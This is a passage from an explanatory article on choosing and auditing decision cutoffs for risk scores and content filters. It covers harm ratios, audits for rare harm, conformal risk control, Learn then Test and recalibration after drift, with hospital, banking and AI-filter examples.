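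The strict limits also appear to cause a lot of harm. With a ratio between 20 and 40, a hospital should respond to any risk above roughly 2% to 5%, and about 11% of these patients died. An alert for every patient would score about 0.2 to 0.3 on the same cost scale, around half the score of the best permitted model on MIMIC-IV. No hospital should do that, because staff would stop responding. Either a false alarm must therefore do more harm than the ratio implies, or the hospital should pay for more staff. In a survey of intensive-care doctors in South Korea, the median respondent wanted a precision of at least 28.5%, well below the 50% used here.

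### Testing below the cutoff

The number of misses in the first table is right only if the scores are calibrated. Below-threshold testing checks calibration where it matters most. Staff compare the share of true cases in the sample with the probability at which the system should act.

For the worse model with its working cutoff at 0.5, a sample of 300 outputs scored 0.1 would contain about 30 harmful ones, which puts the true rate between roughly 7% and 14% with 95% confidence. The whole interval is above 5%, so an operator with a ratio of 19 should lower the cutoff or add the capacity to do so. If the cutoff is at 0.1 on the first day, a sample of 300 outputs from the row below would contain about three harmful ones. The true rate is then probably under 2.6%, so the cutoff can stay where it is.

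U.S. Bank ran tests like these but had no stated rate at which it would have to act. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, says that banks usually judge the result against their "risk appetite". That is a sensible standard if the bank sets it before seeing the results.

A failed test shows that the cutoff is too high but not how far to lower it. Vis compared five search strategies on simulated transactions, with 20 candidate cutoffs and a sample of 264 transactions for each test. Bisection, which tests the middle candidate and discards half the remaining range each time, worked best. It needed the fewest reviews and ended close to the correct cutoff. Searching 20 candidates takes about five rounds, or some 1,300 reviews. Real transactions may be less orderly, and Vis recommends further experiments on them.

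### Random audits and rare harm

Staff who sample only from just under the cutoff will miss harmful outputs that the filter scored much lower, such as the 900 scored 0.001. To find those, they have to sample from everything that passed, as platforms do when they measure prevalence.

As with tests for catastrophes, finding no harm in n random cases rules out only rates above about 3/n. An operator who finds no harm in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of exactly 1% the chance of 300 harmless cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a slightly different calculation, which gives 58 cases for a limit of 5%, 298 for 1% and 597 for 0.5%.

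A rate below 1% may not be reassuring. The filter passes 990,000 outputs on the first day, and 1% of those is 9,900, more than twice the number of harmful outputs the model produces. In fact, 1,800 harmful outputs reach users that day, or 0.18% of the outputs it passes. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no harmful outputs about 58% of the time.

The number of reviews needed also grows with the severity of the harm. If missing a harmful output is R times as bad as a false block, reviewers need to see about 3 × (1 + R) harmless cases in a row to show that the rate of harm among passed outputs is below the cutoff of 1/(1 + R). That is 60 cases when R is 19 and 300 when R is 99. If R were 100,000, it would take about 300,000 cases, or a month's work for all 200 staff.

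An audit of 300 cases is nearly useless for measuring harm of that kind. Even if every case is harmless, the rate could still be almost 1%, and passing an output could do as much damage on average as nearly 1,000 false blocks. If the true rate were one in a million, even the 300,000 reviews would probably not include an example. Operators who worry about rare disasters have to look for them deliberately, by paying people to attack the filter or by sampling heavily from suspicious traffic, and accept that they will not have a good estimate of the rate.

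### Conformal risk control

Some statistical methods choose a cutoff that keeps a measured loss under a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give one that works with any model, even a badly calibrated one. It needs three things from the operator:

- a set of n labelled cases
- a loss for each case, with a known maximum B, that never rises as the cutoff becomes more cautious
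- a limit α on the average loss

For each cutoff, the operator calculates R, the average loss on the labelled cases. The method then takes the least cautious cutoff for which

n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term treats one extra, unseen case as if it had the worst possible loss. The guarantee is that the expected loss on a new case is at most α.

Suppose the example operator wants at most 0.2% of all outputs to be both harmful and passed, and labels 10,000 random outputs. Each harmful output that passes is a miss and has a loss of 1, while all other outputs have a loss of 0. The method therefore accepts a cutoff if it produces at most 19 misses in the sample. A cutoff of 0.1 would produce 18 misses on average. With fewer than 499 labels, the second term alone would exceed the 0.2% limit, and the filter would have to block everything.

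The guarantee holds on average over possible samples, so an individual sample can be misleading. In about 13% of samples, the method would accept a cutoff of 0.5, at which 0.25% of all outputs are harmful and still pass.

In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a model marked the pixels that showed polyps in images of the gut. They set a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed and used 1,000 labelled images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed in the remaining images was 9.87%, so the method met the limit without being much stricter than necessary.

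The guarantee assumes that the new case and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new kind of attack or an update to the language model breaks this assumption.

The method also can't put a limit on total harm directly. Misses fall as the filter becomes more cautious, but total harm in the example falls from 48,600 to 41,600 and then rises to 113,600. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail badly for losses that fall and then rise like this. Their repair counts each case at the worst loss it would have at any more cautious setting. This doesn't help the filter, because its most cautious setting blocks every harmless output, so every harmless output would count as blocked at every cutoff. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to other procedures, provided they are stable, meaning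 roughly that adding one case to the data hardly changes the result.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a related method that gives a stronger guarantee and allows the loss to rise and fall as the cutoff changes. The operator lists candidate cutoffs in advance, sets a limit α on the loss, and chooses δ, the acceptable chance of being wrong. For each candidate, the method assumes the loss exceeds α and calculates how surprising the labelled data would then be. It keeps the candidate only if the data would be very surprising, with a correction for testing many candidates. The operator can avoid this correction by testing the candidates in a fixed order, starting with the most promising, and stopping at the first failure.

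With probability at least 1 − δ, every cutoff on the resulting list meets the limit, so the operator may choose any of them, even using the same data. This makes the method easy to combine with a harm estimate, because the operator can pick the listed cutoff with the lowest estimated total harm.

The stronger guarantee requires more evidence. With the same limit of 0.2%, the same 10,000 labels and a 5% chance of being wrong, Learn then Test would accept a cutoff only if the sample contained at most 12 misses, compared with 19 for conformal risk control. A cutoff of 0.1 would pass about 9% of the time, so the filter would usually end up at 0.01, blocking 100,000 outputs. About 135,000 labels would be needed for a cutoff of 0.1 to pass even half the time.

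### Where the limit comes from

Both methods leave the user to choose the limit α. In the example, with enough labels, limits of 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1% lead to cutoffs of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The user has to base the choice of limit on a law, a promise to customers or an estimate of harm, because it can't be derived from the traffic.

An operator who uses a harm estimate to set a limit on misses should revisit the limit when conditions change. With a ratio of 19, a limit of 0.2% leads to the right cutoff on the first day. After the model gets worse, a cutoff of 0.1 lets through 0.25%, which is above the limit, so an operator who repeats the procedure has to lower the cutoff to 0.01. The filter then blocks 200,000 outputs, and total harm is 205,300, compared with 69,300 at the harm-based cutoff. A fixed limit on misses, unlike a rolling percentile, can be far too strict when a model deteriorates.

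### Fitted and derived cutoffs in the 2026 audit

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* compares several of these rules as gates on models that pick an answer from a list and report a probability. In the main experiment, the models classified short requests to a digital assistant, choosing among five possible intentions for each.

If a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews, the cost formula sends every answer with a confidence below 0.9 to a person. For a commercial model called Jev, this cutoff cost the equivalent of 0.248 reviews per request. A cutoff fitted to minimise cost on 1,000 labelled requests did slightly better, at 0.234. When a wrong action cost as much as 100 reviews, the fitted cutoff could do worse than the formula's. For a version of the open model Laya that had extra training on this task, the fitted cutoff cost 0.90 reviews per request and the formula's cost 0.59. The fitted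 cutoff depended on a few errors in the labelled data.

The formula did badly when probabilities were wrong. For Laya without the extra training, the formula's cutoff gave a loss of 0.99 at a ratio of ten and 3.04 at a ratio of 100. Temperature scaling cut these to 0.79 and 1.28. Sending every request to a person would give a loss of 1.0, so at a ratio of 100 this model should not have been making decisions.

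*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) includes computed examples in which risk never fell as the measured factor rose. Models of the wrong form often came close to the best possible result in these examples when used with a suitable cutoff.

The audit also tested guarantees of the form "at least 99% of the answers the gate accepts are right". A simple rule is to use the lowest cutoff that met the target on labelled data. This rule failed to meet the guarantee in 147 of 190 tests, meaning that its cutoff missed the target in clearly more than 5% of repeated samples. Learn then Test met the guarantee in all 190, but it sent more requests to people. On average, it let Jev decide 478 requests in 1,000, compared with 659 under the simple rule, and let the untrained Laya decide 89 instead of 277.

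These results hold when new requests resemble the labelled ones, but even small differences made them fail. On new requests from the same collection, one model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, and Learn then Test failed to meet a 99% guarantee in 30% of samples. For Jev, a 95% guarantee calibrated on English requests held in only 8 of 51 other language versions. An operator with users in several countries should therefore label a sample of requests in each language.

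### When to set the cutoff again

Several kinds of change can make a cutoff look out of date, and they call for different responses.

| What has changed | Response |
|---|---|
| The harm of a miss or a false alarm, or the action the system takes | Derive the cutoff again |
| The model that produces the scores | Keep the probability, and use labelled cases to find the matching score |
| The number of staff | Keep the derived cutoff as the target, and recalculate the price of capacity |
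| The scores, for no known reason | Leave the cutoff alone and investigate |

A labelled sample from around the cutoff shows whether the traffic has become more harmful or the scores need recalibrating. More harmful traffic may justify paying for more capacity. In either case, a cutoff chosen with conformal risk control or Learn then Test needs newly labelled examples, because the old ones no longer resemble the traffic.

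Statistical significance is a poor trigger for an investigation. With a million outputs a day, chance moves the number scored 0.1 or above by only about 200 either way, so almost any real change in traffic would count as significant. A more useful trigger is a change large enough to matter, such as a flag rate a quarter higher than when the operator derived the cutoff, or a capacity limit that has begun to bind since then.

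The audit also measured how much frequent recalculation helps. It used streams of 9,000 requests that changed partway through, and checked whether each block of 500 met the promised 95% accuracy. After new topics appeared, a frozen cutoff missed the promised accuracy in 94% of blocks, and running Learn then Test again for every block reduced that to 37%. When some requests changed meaning, the figures were 96% and 21%. Unlike a rolling percentile, this procedure uses fresh labels and holds the promised accuracy fixed, so the cutoff becomes stricter when the model gets worse. But it required people to label 302 of every 1,000 requests in the first case and 572 in the second.

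Smaller audits detected the same changes slowly. One system labelled a random 5% of accepted answers, about 25 per block, and retrained its model when those labels showed that the promise was probably broken. It typically first retrained about 1,900 requests after new topics appeared and about 2,800 after requests changed meaning.
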